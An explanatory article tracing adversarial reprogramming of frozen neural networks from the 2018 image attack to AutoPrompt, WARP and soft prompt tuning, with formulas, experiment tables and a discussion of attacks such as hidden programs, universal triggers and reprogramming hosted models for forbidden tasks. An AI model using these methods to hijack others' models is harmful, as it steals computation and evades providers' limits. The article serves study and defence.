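# From adversarial reprogramming to prompt tuning and visual prompting

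## Frozen models and the adversarial program of 2018

Adversarial reprogramming is a technique for making a trained neural network perform a task that its owner never chose. The user leaves the network unchanged, adds the same learned pattern to every input, and assigns new meanings to the outputs. *Adversarial Reprogramming of Neural Networks* (Elsayed, Goodfellow and Sohl-Dickstein, 2018) introduced the technique as an attack. The three Google Brain researchers took networks trained to name the objects in photographs and made them count squares and read handwritten digits. Within four years, other researchers were openly using nearly the same procedure to adapt large models to new tasks with little computation, under the names model reprogramming, prompt tuning and visual prompting.

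### Training, freezing and adapting a network

A neural network is a long calculation whose adjustable numbers, called weights, determine how it turns an input, such as the pixel values of a photograph, into an output. An image classifier outputs a probability for each label in a fixed list. The classifiers that matter most here were trained on about 1.2 million photographs from ImageNet, sorted under 1,000 labels.

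Training adjusts a network's weights to lower its loss, a single number that grows as the outputs get worse. For classifiers, the usual loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the correct label. With 1,000 labels, the loss is 6.9 if the network spreads its probability evenly and 0.01 if it gives the correct label a probability of 0.99. The gradient of the loss measures how fast the loss changes as each weight changes. Gradient descent moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, recalculates the gradient on fresh examples, and repeats this many thousands of times. The same method can calculate how the loss changes with each number in the input while the weights stay fixed. Adversarial reprogramming depends on this.

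Training a large network from scratch is expensive, so people with a new task usually start from a network already trained for another task, called its original task. Fine-tuning continues the training on data for the new task, which changes the network's weights. A frozen model is a trained model whose weights stay fixed while someone adapts it. One way to adapt a frozen model is a linear probe, which trains a single new layer on the model's features, the numbers its last internal layer produces from the new data. *Adaptation of Foundation Models for Medical Image Analysis*, a 2025 survey of adaptation methods, describes the linear probe as the simplest and cheapest form of transfer learning and a common baseline.

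Linear probing is a surprisingly strong baseline for methods that adapt a frozen model. *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (2022) reports that fine-tuning averaged 85.1% accuracy on test data resembling the training data, against 82.9% for linear probing. On test data that differed from the training data, linear probing averaged 66.2%, against 59.3% for fine-tuning. But a linear probe needs the model's internal features, which are unavailable to an outsider who can only send inputs and receive outputs.

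Images and sound reach a network as numbers, so one can add other numbers to them. A language model instead receives text as tokens, such as words or pieces of words, from a fixed vocabulary. It looks up a list of numbers, called an embedding, for each token. One can add 0.3 to an entry in the embedding of "cat", but not to the word itself. For this reason, Neekhara, Hussain and colleagues observed in *Adversarial Reprogramming of Text Classification Neural Networks* (2018) that an additive pattern like the 2018 adversarial program works only on networks with continuous inputs. For text, they learned a transformation between discrete symbols.

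### From adversarial examples to a program

The 2018 technique grew out of research on adversarial examples. *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy from the US standards agency NIST (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), defines an adversarial example as a modified test input that makes a deployed model misclassify or misbehave. Researchers had found such inputs for simple spam filters by 2004. In 2013 two groups independently found an effective general method for images. They computed the gradient of a suitable loss with respect to an image's pixels and followed it until the classifier's output changed. The change to the image can be too small for a person to notice.

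Each of those perturbations was made for a single image. Later work found universal perturbations, which cause errors on most images they are added to. Another group designed an "adversarial patch", an object that makes many classifiers output one chosen label, such as "toaster", when it is in the camera's view. Elsayed and colleagues also used one perturbation for all inputs, which they called an adversarial program. Unlike a patch, which is meant to produce the same wrong output every time, the program is meant to make the network's outputs vary with the input and be correct for another task. The network computes these outputs, so the attacker does not have to work them out in advance for each new input.

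In general form, reprogramming wraps a frozen model in two further steps:

prediction = h( f( g(x) ) )

Here x is an input from the new task. The input transformation g turns it into something the frozen model f accepts, and the output mapping h translates f's output into an answer for the new task. This construction is called adversarial reprogramming when an attacker picks the task, and model reprogramming when it is used openly as a method of adaptation. *Model Reprogramming Demystified* (Chung, Fan and colleagues, 2025) formulates it as the problem of finding, among the permitted choices, the pair of g and h that gives the smallest average squared error on the new data while f is held constant. *On the Learnability of Model Reprogramming* (Ye, Chen and Liu, 2026) starts from the same three parts.

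A small experiment by Ye and colleagues illustrates the division of labour. They froze networks that classify upright handwritten digits only as 0 to 9. The new task was to tell whether digits lying on their side were odd or even. The input transformation could rotate the image by any number of quarter turns, and the output mapping could freely assign each of the ten digits to "odd" or "even". With both choices open, 50 labelled examples were enough to bring the error below 1%.

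They then removed one freedom at a time, and more data did not make up for either loss. Without the rotation, one of the networks still had an error of 39.8% after 3,200 examples, because a network trained on upright digits groups sideways odd and even digits together, and no relabelling can separate them. With the rotation restored but an output mapping that could only split the digits at a threshold (low digits one answer, high digits the other), the error was 36.1%. In this case the frozen network distinguished the digits, but the mapping was too crude to use the distinction.

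### The formula and the square-counting task

Elsayed and colleagues assumed an attacker who has the target network's weights. Their input transformation places a small image in the middle of a large one and fills the rest with the program. The program is

P = tanh(W ⊙ M)

W is a grid of trainable numbers with the dimensions of a full ImageNet picture: height, width and three colour channels. M is a mask, a grid of the same size that holds 0 where the small image goes and 1 everywhere else. The symbol ⊙ means multiplication entry by entry, so the mask wipes out the part of W that would lie over the small image. The function tanh squeezes any number into the range between −1 and 1, which is the range of the rescaled pixel values that the networks accept, and since tanh(0) is 0, the program adds nothing to the middle. If X̃ is the small image padded out to full size, the network receives

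X_adv = X̃ + P

The mask is optional. Elsayed and colleagues used it to make the program's action easier to see in pictures, and other versions lay the program over the data. *Prime Once, then Reprogram Locally* (2026) still presents the formula as the input transformation of an established method.

The output mapping was a hard-coded table. For a task with ten answers, the simplest table pairs them with the first ten ImageNet labels, which Zheng, Feng and colleagues (2021), in *Why Adversarial Reprogramming Works, When It Fails*, list in order: tench, goldfish, white shark, tiger shark, hammerhead, electric ray, stingray, cock, hen, ostrich. The training then looks for the W that minimises, over the examples of the new task,

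−log Pr(ImageNet label paired with y, given X_adv) + λ‖W‖²

where y is the correct answer in the new task. The first term is the ordinary classification loss, with the paired label standing in for the right answer. The second is λ times the sum of the squares of all the entries of W, a penalty on large values that discourages the program from fitting accidents of the training examples.

The simplest of their tasks was counting. They generated images of 36 × 36 pixels with between one and ten white squares, each 9 pixels wide and framed in black, at random places on a grid of sixteen positions. They put each image in the centre of a 299 × 299 frame, and the program filled the rest. The frame has 299 × 299 × 3 = 268,203 values and the small image takes up 36 × 36 × 3 = 3,888 of them, which leaves 264,315 trainable values for the program. The first ten ImageNet labels, which are unrelated to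 numbers, stand for the counts in order: "tench" means one square, "goldfish" two, "white shark" three, and so on up to "ostrich" for ten.

For an image with three squares, the attacker runs the frozen network on the framed picture and looks up the probability of "white shark". At the start it may be around 0.001, for a loss of 6.9. The gradient, traced back through the network to the frame's pixels, shows whether each of their 264,315 values should go up or down to raise that probability. For an image with four squares, the gradient is computed for "tiger shark" instead. The optimiser averages the gradients over a batch of images (20 or 50 on each of four processors, depending on the network), updates only the frame, and repeats this for up to 100,000 steps.

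After training, the attacker only has to add the stored program to each new image, send the result to the target network, and look up the returned label in the table. The target network does nearly all the computation.

### Why the model has to be nonlinear

Adding a constant pattern to the input only adds a constant to each unit in the network's first layer, because w·(X̃ + P) = w·X̃ + w·P. The program is therefore equivalent to a first-layer bias, and it is surprising that a set of constants can turn a classifier of fish into a counter.

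In a purely linear model, an adversarial program can only shift the scores of all inputs by the same amount. Suppose the input consists of a data value x and a program value θ, and the model outputs "yes" when the score 2x + 3θ is above zero. For x = −1, 0 and 1, the scores are 3θ − 2, 3θ and 3θ + 2. Changing θ raises or lowers all three together, so their order and spacing stay the same. An attacker can push the model towards "yes" or "no", but no value of θ will make it treat 0 differently from both −1 and 1, even if the meanings of "yes" and "no" are swapped.

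Now let the score be |x + θ|, which a network can compute with two simple nonlinear units. With θ = 1, the scores for −1, 0 and 1 are 0, 1 and 2, so the outputs are no, yes, yes. With θ = −1, the scores are 2, 1 and 0, so the outputs are yes, yes, no. With θ = 0, the scores are 1, 0 and 1, so the outputs are yes, no, yes. The program changes how the score depends on x, whereas in the linear case it could only shift the score. Elsayed and colleagues argued more generally that reprogramming requires nonlinear interactions between data and program, and that deep networks have many of these. They contrasted this with ordinary adversarial examples, where an attack that treats the network as approximately linear is enough to cause many errors.

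### Results on six networks

The targets were six image classifiers with publicly available weights, from the Inception and ResNet families. Besides the counting task, Elsayed and colleagues tried MNIST, a standard collection of small greyscale images of handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. They also tried MNIST with the pixels of each digit shuffled, and ordinary MNIST on untrained networks of the same design with random weights. Guessing would give about 10% accuracy on the MNIST and CIFAR-10 tasks. The figures below are accuracies in per cent, measured on test images where the task has a separate test set.

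| Network | Counting | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | Shuffled MNIST | MNIST, untrained network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception V3 | 99.93 | 97.53 | 69.11 | 97.09 | 45.39 |
| Inception V4 | 99.99 | 96.46 | 66.83 | 97.15 | 18.61 |
| Inception-ResNet V2 | 99.94 | 97.44 | 67.19 | 96.83 | 11.35 |
| ResNet V2 152 | 97.63 | 95.34 | 62.10 | 96.91 | 10.32 |
| ResNet V2 101 | 98.43 | 96.64 | 63.01 | 96.78 | 17.56 |
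| ResNet V2 50 | 99.66 | 94.96 | 58.58 | 97.17 | 93.25 |

The counting figures are the highest but the least informative. There are only 58,650 ways to place one to ten squares on sixteen positions, fewer than the 100,000 images that Elsayed and colleagues sampled for the evaluation, so this task cannot show whether a program works on images it was not trained on. The MNIST task can show this, and for every network the accuracy on unseen test digits was within 0.6 percentage points of the accuracy on the training digits, which rules out simple memorisation.

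Accuracy on CIFAR-10 was much lower, at 59 to 69%. That is far above chance, but the same networks pick the right one of 1,000 labels for 76 to 80% of ImageNet photographs. Elsayed and colleagues compared the result to that of typical fully connected networks, whose design does not encode which pixels are neighbours. The comparison is a little disappointing because ImageNet networks have learned a great deal about what objects look like, and little of it seems to have carried over, even though the new task was also to recognise objects in photographs. They did not run a linear probe on the same networks to measure how much of that learning went unused.

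The experiment with shuffled digits supports the same conclusion. Elsayed and colleagues tested whether reprogramming works because digits resemble photographs, for instance in their edges and strokes, by scrambling the pixels to destroy any resemblance. (The scramble has to be the same for every digit, or little beyond the amount of ink would survive.) Accuracy hardly changed, and it rose on four of the six networks. They concluded that the transfer of knowledge between similar kinds of data does not explain reprogramming, and that reprogramming across quite different domains should be possible. This seems right for MNIST, but it may not hold for harder tasks, because even classifiers that ignore the arrangement of pixels can do well on MNIST.

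The last column of the table suggests that the networks' original training matters, even if resemblance to the original data does not. With random weights, four of the six networks stayed below 20% accuracy, one reached 45%, and only ResNet V2 50 came close to its trained counterpart. Elsayed and colleagues found this surprising, since random networks are known to have a rich structure that a program might exploit. They suggested that the random weights may be badly scaled, which would make the program difficult to train, and left open whether the right programs do not exist or are just hard to find.

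Zheng and colleagues looked for the cause in the gradients. To a first approximation, a program lowers the loss by moving each of its pixels as far as allowed in the direction that helps on average, and the total gain is the sum of the absolute values of the averaged slopes. If different images pull a pixel in opposite directions, the slopes cancel and the gain vanishes. (In a purely linear classifier the pulls of the different classes cancel as soon as the average predictions match the share of each class in the data, which is the two-number example in another guise.)

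They tried fourteen combinations of network, original task and new task. Accuracy correlated at 0.98 with the agreement between the gradients after the program was trained. Agreement before that training did not correlate significantly with success, so the measure is more useful for explaining failures than for predicting them. Untrained networks again did badly, reaching 20.5% and 11.8% on MNIST. Some trained networks did badly too. A small network that recognises Chinese handwritten digits reached only 19.1% on Arabic ones, although the two tasks are very similar. In their experiments, reprogramming worked best when the network was large, its training data were large and varied, and the new task was simple.

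In *Adversarial Reprogramming Revisited*, Englert and Lazić (2022) proved that programs of arbitrarily high accuracy exist for certain random two-layer networks and simple two-class tasks. They also brought six untrained image networks to between 72.0% and 91.8% accuracy on MNIST by first setting the layers that rescale signals inside each network to sensible values. This supports the suspicion about scaling, at least for an easy task and a program with many thousands of free values. Ye and colleagues found untrained networks near chance in their odd-or-even test, but their input transformation could only rotate the image.

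### Defences and hidden programs

The standard defence against adversarial examples was, and largely still is, adversarial training, in which the developer adds adversarial examples with their correct labels to the training data. Elsayed and colleagues tested one adversarially trained network, a version of Inception V3. Reprogrammed for MNIST, it reached 97.52% accuracy, compared with 97.53% for the ordinary version. They gave three likely reasons why adversarial training made so little difference. The attacker wants a new function rather than a particular mistake; the program can be large, whereas adversarial training prepares a network for small perturbations; and a defence built around the original data may not work on data from another task. A test of one network on one easy task is weak evidence about defences in general, but the reasons would apply to other networks as well.

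A frame of coloured noise around a digit is easy to spot, so Elsayed and colleagues tried to make the attack less visible, using Inception V3 and MNIST. They shrank the program to a small number of pixels, and in a separate test they limited the change to each pixel to a small percentage of its range, which made the program nearly imperceptible. Reprogramming still worked in both cases, though accuracy fell with the very small programs. Zheng and colleagues measured the effect of size. AlexNet, an older ImageNet model, classified 90.1% of MNIST digits correctly with a program that filled a square 224 pixels wide, 84.6% at 128 pixels and 76.5% at 64 pixels. EfficientNet, a more recent design, scored 90.6%, 84.0% and 70.6% at the same sizes.

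The most elaborate version hid the digit along with the program. Elsayed and colleagues shuffled the digit's pixels to make it unrecognizable, scaled the digit and program down to a small fraction of the possible brightness, and added the result to an ordinary ImageNet photograph, using the same one for every digit. The resulting image looks like a normal picture, slightly grainy at most. The network still classified the hidden digits, though again with lower accuracy. They thought that choosing a better photograph and hiding the digit and program more cleverly could make detection even harder.

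### What the authors feared and hoped

Elsayed and colleagues compared their attack to two older ideas from computer security. In parasitic computing, someone exploits quirks of network protocols to make other people's machines solve a problem. A "weird machine" is software that can be made to run unintended code by carefully crafted inputs. Reprogramming resembles both, but the attacker gains use of only the neural network, not access to the computer that hosts it.

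The most direct danger named in "Adversarial Reprogramming of Neural Networks" was the theft of computation. If a company that hosts photographs ran a classifier in the cloud, an attacker might reprogram it to solve captchas, the picture puzzles websites use to block automated sign-ups, and then open spam accounts. A more serious danger, according to the paper, was that someone might use a model for a task that violates the code of ethics of its provider, the party that runs the model and decides what it may do for users. The paper also raised the possibility that AI assistants could be turned into spies or spam bots. Its most speculative worry concerned recurrent networks, which process a sequence step by step and can in principle carry out any computation. If an attacker found inputs that made such a network perform a few elementary operations, such as raising or lowering a counter, the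 attacker could combine them into programs for many kinds of tasks.

None of this happened in the experiments. The targets were downloaded copies of public networks, and the attacker had their weights. An attacker who has the weights can run or fine-tune the copy, and has little reason to steal anything. The theft makes sense only if a program learned on a copy also works on the hosted service, or if the attacker can learn one without the weights. Later researchers did learn programs without the weights. As Zheng and colleagues note, this can be done by querying a model repeatedly and observing its predictions. Even so, a thief in 2018 would have gained only a mediocre classifier of small pictures. The fear about forbidden tasks has held up better, because it does not require computation to be worth stealing, and because the models that providers now host can do far more than label images.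 But whether a task is forbidden depends on who has the right to set the model's task, which the formula does not specify.

In the same paper, Elsayed and colleagues suggested that "dynamical reuse of neural circuits" should be practical, since one set of trained weights could name objects, count squares and recognize scrambled digits with only a stored pattern to switch between tasks. They expected such systems to be easier to repurpose, more flexible, and more efficient because many tasks would share the same computation. By 2022 Englert and Lazić could cite several uses of this kind, including the classification of medical images and time series.

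## Word-level adversarial reprogramming of language models

The 2018 attack trained its program by adjusting pixels in small steps. This does not work with words, because a small step away from one word's embedding almost always ends at a point that matches no word. A text program has to be picked from a fixed vocabulary, and the number of possible programs grows exponentially with length. RoBERTa, the language model used in most of the experiments below, has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, which allows about 10²⁸ six-token programs.

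*Adversarial Reprogramming of Text Classification Neural Networks* used hard prompts, which are programs made of real tokens. AutoPrompt (2020) later searched for a hard prompt to add to the text, and WARP (2021) learned a soft prompt, a list of embeddings that need not match any token.

### AutoPrompt's search over real tokens

AutoPrompt and WARP both use masked language models, which are trained to fill in blanks marked by a special mask token. The model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of belonging in the blank. To make such a model classify film reviews as positive or negative, one can add "this movie was" and a blank to each review, then compare the probabilities of "fantastic" and "terrible". The added words are the program, and the output mapping assigns "fantastic" to positive and "terrible" to negative.

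*AutoPrompt* (Shin, Razeghi and colleagues, 2020) automated the choice of both. Its program is a handful of "trigger" tokens that are the same for every review and start out as mask tokens. At each step, the search calculates the gradient of the right answer's log-probability with respect to the embedding at one trigger position. It then takes the dot product of this gradient with the embedding of every token in the vocabulary to estimate roughly how much each token would help.

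Suppose embeddings had only two numbers and the gradient were (1, −2). A token at (0.9, −0.3) would score 0.9 + 0.6 = 1.5, and a token at (0.2, 0.4) would score 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6, so the first looks better. But the gradient describes the effect of small changes to an embedding, and swapping one token for another is a large change. AutoPrompt therefore uses the scores only to shortlist 10 to 100 tokens, then runs the model with each one and keeps the one that works best.

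The search came from research on attacks. *HotFlip* (2017) used gradients to estimate which single-character change would most increase a text classifier's loss. *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP* (2019) used gradients to find token sequences that work as an attack whatever text they are attached to. Shin and colleagues adapted the trigger search to raise the probability of correct answers, so that they could measure what a language model had learned before any fine-tuning.

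They also chose the answer words automatically. They trained a small classifier on the model's features at the blank, used it to score every word in the vocabulary, and kept the few highest-scoring words for each class. The probability of a class is the sum of the probabilities of its words.

On SST-2, a set of film-review sentences labelled positive or negative, RoBERTa reached 91.4% accuracy with AutoPrompt and 85.2% with the handwritten prompt above. A linear probe reached 88.8% and full fine-tuning 96.7%. With BERT, an older and smaller model, AutoPrompt reached 82.3%, slightly below BERT's linear probe. The best program for RoBERTa was "atmosphere alot dialogue Clone totally", which a person would be unlikely to write. On two other datasets, one about paraphrase and one about whether one sentence follows from another, neither handwritten nor automatic prompts did much better than chance.

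Shin and colleagues called their search "sometimes brittle", because it changes one token at a time and can get stuck. There may be no efficient method that always avoids this. *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proved that finding the best hard prompt of reasonable length is NP-hard, by showing that a solver for it could also solve 3-SAT logic puzzles. This is a worst-case result, so a good prompt for an ordinary task may be much easier to find.

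### How WARP works

*WARP* (Hambardzumyan, Khachatrian and May, 2021), short for Word-level Adversarial ReProgramming, trains embeddings directly instead of searching for tokens. It closely follows the setup of Elsayed and colleagues, but there is no attacker, and the purpose is to adapt a model efficiently.

For a review such as "a real joy", RoBERTa's lookup table turns each token into an embedding of 1,024 numbers. A template then inserts the prompt, which consists of trainable vectors of the same length, before and after the review, and places the mask token after the review. For tasks about a pair of sentences, prompt vectors go before, between and after the two sentences, and the mask token always goes between them.

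The frozen model processes the whole sequence as it would any text and produces a vector f at the position of the mask token. Ordinarily it would now compare f with the embedding of every token in the vocabulary to find the likeliest word for the blank. WARP replaces this last comparison with a much shorter one, against one trainable vector per class. These class embeddings are called verbalizers, and each acts as an invented word that could fill the blank. The score of a class is the dot product of its vector with f, and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

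P(y | x) = exp(v_y · f) / Σ_c exp(v_c · f)

Here v_y is the embedding of class y, and the sum runs over all the classes. If "positive" scores 2.0 and "negative" 0.5, the probability of "positive" is 7.39 / (7.39 + 1.65) = 0.82. For a positive review the loss is −log 0.82, or about 0.20.

Training adjusts the prompt and class embeddings to minimise −log P(y | x) over the examples of the new task. (The paper's formula maximises this quantity, which would reward wrong answers, but this is a misprint, since the accompanying text describes minimising the loss.) The attention layers, the feed-forward layers and all the ordinary word embeddings stay frozen. This includes the embeddings of the review itself, just as the masked program of 2018 left the small picture in the middle unchanged.

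The largest version in the main experiments has 20 prompt embeddings. For a task with three classes, the trainable numbers are

20 × 1,024 + 3 × 1,024 = 20,480 + 3,072 = 23,552

RoBERTa has about 355 million weights, some 15,000 times the number of trainable values in WARP's program and class embeddings combined. The frame that made an image classifier count squares had 264,315 trainable values, eleven times as many as WARP.

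WARP learns its output mapping, whereas the 2018 attack used a fixed table. It also needs more access to the model than a finished AutoPrompt program, which anyone can type into a copy. A WARP user has to feed in raw embeddings and read out the internal vector f.

### Results on GLUE

Hambardzumyan and colleagues tested WARP on GLUE, a set of nine language-understanding tasks. It averaged 81.6 on the test set, against 88.1 for fully fine-tuned RoBERTa. GLUE was no longer a demanding test by then, since the best model on the leaderboard scored 90.8, above the human baseline of 87.1. The result shows how well a frozen model of that time could perform with a small program.

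WARP scored higher than every leaderboard entry with fewer than 25 million trainable parameters, but the entries shown for comparison were built on weaker models than RoBERTa, which makes the result less impressive. Hambardzumyan and colleagues also tested adapters, small trainable layers inserted throughout a frozen network, in the same RoBERTa model. The adapters were more accurate, averaging 88.3 on the development set with about 3 million trainable parameters, while WARP averaged 84.8 with less than a hundredth as many.

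They also varied the number of prompt embeddings. The scores below are from the development sets. RTE asks whether one sentence follows from another and has only 2,490 training examples.

| Method | Trainable numbers (three classes) | GLUE average | SST-2 | RTE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier on frozen features | 3,072 | 71.0 | 88.4 | 59.2 |
| WARP, 0 prompt embeddings | 3,072 | 72.4 | 89.8 | 72.2 |
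| WARP, 1 | 4,096 | 78.8 | 93.8 | 72.6 |
| WARP, 2 | 5,120 | 79.9 | 94.3 | 69.7 |
| WARP, 4 | 7,168 | 80.4 | 95.9 | 68.2 |
| WARP, 8 | 11,264 | 82.1 | 95.4 | 72.9 |
| WARP, 20 | 23,552 | 84.8 | 96.0 | 75.8 |
| Full fine-tuning | 355 million | 88.9 | 96.4 | 86.6 |

The row with no prompt embeddings is the most useful for judging the idea. In that setting, the model receives only the text and a mask token, and only the class embeddings adapt it to the task, so the method is little more than a linear probe. Adding one prompt embedding raises the average by 6.4 points, and adding twenty raises it by 12.4. The program at the input therefore improves performance beyond what a learned output mapping can achieve alone.

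RTE is an exception to the pattern. Its score fluctuates between 68 and 76 as the prompt grows, probably because there are too few examples to train the program well. Starting from embeddings trained on MNLI, a much larger dataset for the same kind of question, raised the score to 86.3, almost level with fine-tuning. WARP did worst on CoLA, which asks whether a sentence is grammatically acceptable, scoring 53.9 on the test set against 67.8 for fine-tuning. Hambardzumyan and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of turning that question into a blank to be filled.

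### Learning from 32 examples

WARP can also start from a handwritten prompt. Hambardzumyan and colleagues tested this with the language model ALBERT on RTE and on CommitmentBank (CB), a similar task with three classes, using only 32 labelled examples per task. They initialised the prompt embeddings to those of a handwritten template and the class embeddings to those of words such as "yes", "no" and "maybe". Each ALBERT embedding has only 128 numbers, so each program had 1,024 trainable numbers. The final answer was a majority vote of 20 separately trained programs.

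They compared this with GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights and simply read the examples as part of its input, and with PET and its iterative version iPET. Those two methods fine-tune all of ALBERT on handwritten fill-in-the-blank patterns, and they also learn from unlabelled text. The test scores were:

| Method | Numbers trained | CB accuracy | CB F1 | RTE accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | none | 75.6 | 52.0 | 69.0 |
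| PET | 255 million | 87.2 | 60.2 | 67.2 |
| iPET | 255 million | 88.8 | 79.9 | 70.8 |
| WARP | 1,024 per program | 82.4 | 70.2 | 69.1 |

F1 here gives rare classes the same weight as common ones. Hambardzumyan and colleagues concluded that WARP beats GPT-3 and PET but not iPET. That conclusion is generous, because WARP leads GPT-3 on RTE by a tenth of a point and PET has the higher accuracy on CB. Still, matching GPT-3 on these tasks with a model hundreds of times smaller, after training about a thousand parameters, was a notable result in 2021. The result does not show how learned prompts compare with today's language models.

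### Hard and soft prompts as search spaces

A soft prompt can copy the token embeddings of any hard prompt exactly, so a perfect search would find a soft prompt that fits the training data at least as well as the best hard prompt of the same length. *Prefix-Tuning* (2021) makes this argument and ranks hard prompts below learned input embeddings in expressive power.

On SST-2, AutoPrompt's best version, with three or six tokens, reached 91.2% on the development set, and WARP reached 93.8% with a single prompt embedding. But WARP also trained its class embeddings, and training those alone, with no prompt, gave 89.8%. We therefore cannot credit the whole 2.6-point difference between the methods to the prompt.

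A cleaner test needs a vocabulary small enough to try every hard prompt. Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*, trained small networks to predict coin flips, so there were only two tokens and 64 possible hard prompts of length six. The new task was to predict a coin that lands on one chosen side 20% of the time. A soft prompt of six embeddings made the network's predictions optimal, and none of the 64 hard prompts did. Since the search was exhaustive, AutoPrompt's kind of brittleness cannot explain the gap. The soft prompt put the network into internal states that no sequence of six real tokens could produce. (It still had limits. No soft prompt made the network optimal on a mixture of two coins, which some methods that change the weights could do.)

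Yu and colleagues proved a related result. For some sets of questions, hard prompts of reasonable length cannot steer any transformer to every possible set of answers. Earlier proofs had shown that soft prompts can make a transformer memorise any finite dataset. The two results rest on different assumptions, as Yu and colleagues point out, so they do not show how much hard and soft prompts differ in what they can do on any actual model.

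A larger search space helps less when data are scarce. With ten prompt tokens each and a few hundred training examples or fewer, WARP and AutoPrompt did not differ significantly on SST-2, and WARP did better only with more examples. A plausible reason is that AutoPrompt's hard prompt has less capacity to overfit. Its ten tokens, chosen from a vocabulary of 50,000, can encode only about 156 bits of information about the training set, while WARP's ten embeddings have 10,240 adjustable numbers, more than a few hundred reviews can determine.

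### What the learned embeddings look like

Hambardzumyan and colleagues looked up the vocabulary tokens closest to each learned embedding. They found nothing meaningful in the prompts. The closest tokens for SST-2 include "charms", "sorely", "forums" and fragments of words, and the prompt for CoLA had barely moved from its initial mask tokens. Some class embeddings were readable. The one for negative reviews was closest to "defective", the one for positive reviews to "important", and the one for contradiction in MNLI to "Unless". Others were closest to "470" or to pieces of words. The class embeddings are probably easier to read because they take the place of words that could fill the blank, where the model was trained to put sensible words.

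Even when a soft prompt can be read as text, the text may describe a different task from the one the prompt performs. In *Prompt Waywardness*, Khashabi, Lyu and colleagues (2021) trained soft prompts for five classification tasks with an added penalty that pulled them towards a chosen text, such as the instructions for an unrelated task. They tried 62 such texts on a version of GPT-2. On average, the resulting prompts lost about 2% of their accuracy or less, and on four of the five tasks their nearest tokens reproduced the chosen text almost word for word.

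Replacing a soft prompt's embeddings with their nearest tokens also loses all of the prompt's gain, according to *Towards Interpretable Soft Prompts* (2025). Kongsomjit, Goyal and Whitehill (2026), in *Learning to Translate from Soft to Hard LLM Prompts*, had more success by training a language model to translate soft prompts into descriptions of their tasks. When used as prompts, these descriptions kept on average 32% of the original performance. Words can therefore express some of the information in a soft prompt, but looking up the nearest tokens is a poor way to recover it.

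### Program and data in one medium

Hambardzumyan and colleagues thought reprogramming less surprising in text than in images. Nothing in a photograph classifier's training resembles an instruction, so it is not obvious why surrounding digits with a particular pattern of pixels should make it classify them. A language model, by contrast, is trained on many texts in which some words determine what should follow others, and many tasks can be restated as text to complete. They describe language as "a shared space for both program and data".

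Some of the results support this. With eight prompt embeddings, starting from a handwritten prompt raised the RTE score from 72.9 to 80.1, so human-readable words also gave training a better starting point. The poor result on CoLA is also consistent with this, if that task is hard to restate as filling in a blank.

However, the argument explains handwritten prompts better than learned ones. AutoPrompt's best program is a string of words that would not appear together in an ordinary sentence, and WARP's prompts are not words. Genewein and colleagues found that a soft prompt could make an untrained transformer, which has learned nothing about its tokens, predict coin flips fairly well. Some of a soft prompt's effect must therefore come from how its numerical values change the network's computation, much as with the pixel frames. The shared medium probably makes a good program easier to find,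 but it cannot be the only reason that such programs exist.

### Serving many tasks from one model

The practical case for WARP is about storage. A company that fine-tunes a separate model for each of N tasks has to store N × M numbers, where M is the size of the model. With WARP it stores the model once and adds a small program for each task, which comes to

M + N × E × (C + K)

where E is the length of an embedding, C the number of classes and K the number of prompt embeddings. For 1,000 three-class tasks on RoBERTa with 20 prompt embeddings each, fine-tuning needs 355 billion numbers and WARP about 379 million. Linear probes would need even less, about 358 million, but they perform much worse.

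The tasks can also share computation. Because the weights are the same for every task, the company can attach the right task's prompt to each incoming text, process texts for many tasks in one batch, and apply the class embeddings at the end. Hambardzumyan and colleagues had in mind services that offer each customer its own model. Shin and colleagues had made the same point about AutoPrompt's storage needs, using GPT-3's many users as their example.

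The plan to share one base model across tasks caught on, but mostly through low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. LoRA freezes the original weights and learns a pair of small matrices for each layer, whose product is added to that layer's weights. *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (2026) gives the storage for N tasks as one base model plus N small adapters, the same form as WARP's formula. When a model serves only one task, the operator can merge the adapter into the weights, so that it adds no running time. A prompt always lengthens the input, and in models that generate text it also takes up some of the memory that holds intermediate results for earlier tokens.

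Kliukovkin (2026), in *How Are Multi-Adapter LLM Serving Systems Evaluated?*, reviewed 62 systems for serving many variants of one base model, most of them built around LoRA. The review described operators with "hundreds to millions of variants" attached to a single model, but among the 47 systems with a reported figure, the median main experiment used 20 adapters. Only ten systems had any reported run with 1,000 or more.

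## Prompt tuning and prefix tuning with soft prompts

For each new task, WARP trained class embeddings at the output as well as a prompt at the input. *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning* (Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant, 2021) presented prompt tuning, which trains only a soft prompt placed before the text. On a model with 11 billion weights, it performed as well as fine-tuning. How much one can do with a frozen language model through its input alone depends on whether that result holds for other models and tasks.

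### A trained matrix in front of the text

Lester and colleagues used T5, a family of Google models that read text and write text. T5 first looks up an embedding of e numbers for each of the n tokens in the input, which gives a matrix X_e with n rows and e columns. The soft prompt is another matrix, P_e, with p rows and e columns. Prompt tuning stacks the two,

[P_e ; X_e], a matrix with p + n rows and e columns,

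and the frozen model processes the stack like an ordinary text of p + n tokens. Training minimises

−log Pr(Y | [P ; X])

where Y is the correct answer. The gradient passes back through the whole model, but only the p × e numbers in P_e change.

The answer Y is also text. To classify an input, the model writes out the name of the class, and the output mapping is a fixed rule for reading that name. The same method therefore works for tasks with longer answers, whereas WARP fills a single blank and can only classify.

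The largest T5 model, XXL, has 11 billion weights and embeddings of 4,096 numbers. A prompt of five tokens comes to

5 × 4,096 = 20,480

trainable numbers, or one for every 540,000 or so weights. At four bytes per number, the prompt takes up 80 KiB, while each fine-tuned copy of XXL takes up 42 GiB. In their main experiments, Lester and colleagues used prompts of 100 tokens, or 409,600 numbers for XXL.

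### Prefix tuning reaches into every layer

At about the same time, Li and Liang proposed prefix tuning in *Prefix-Tuning*. It changes the model's computation at more points than prompt tuning does, though people easily confuse the two.

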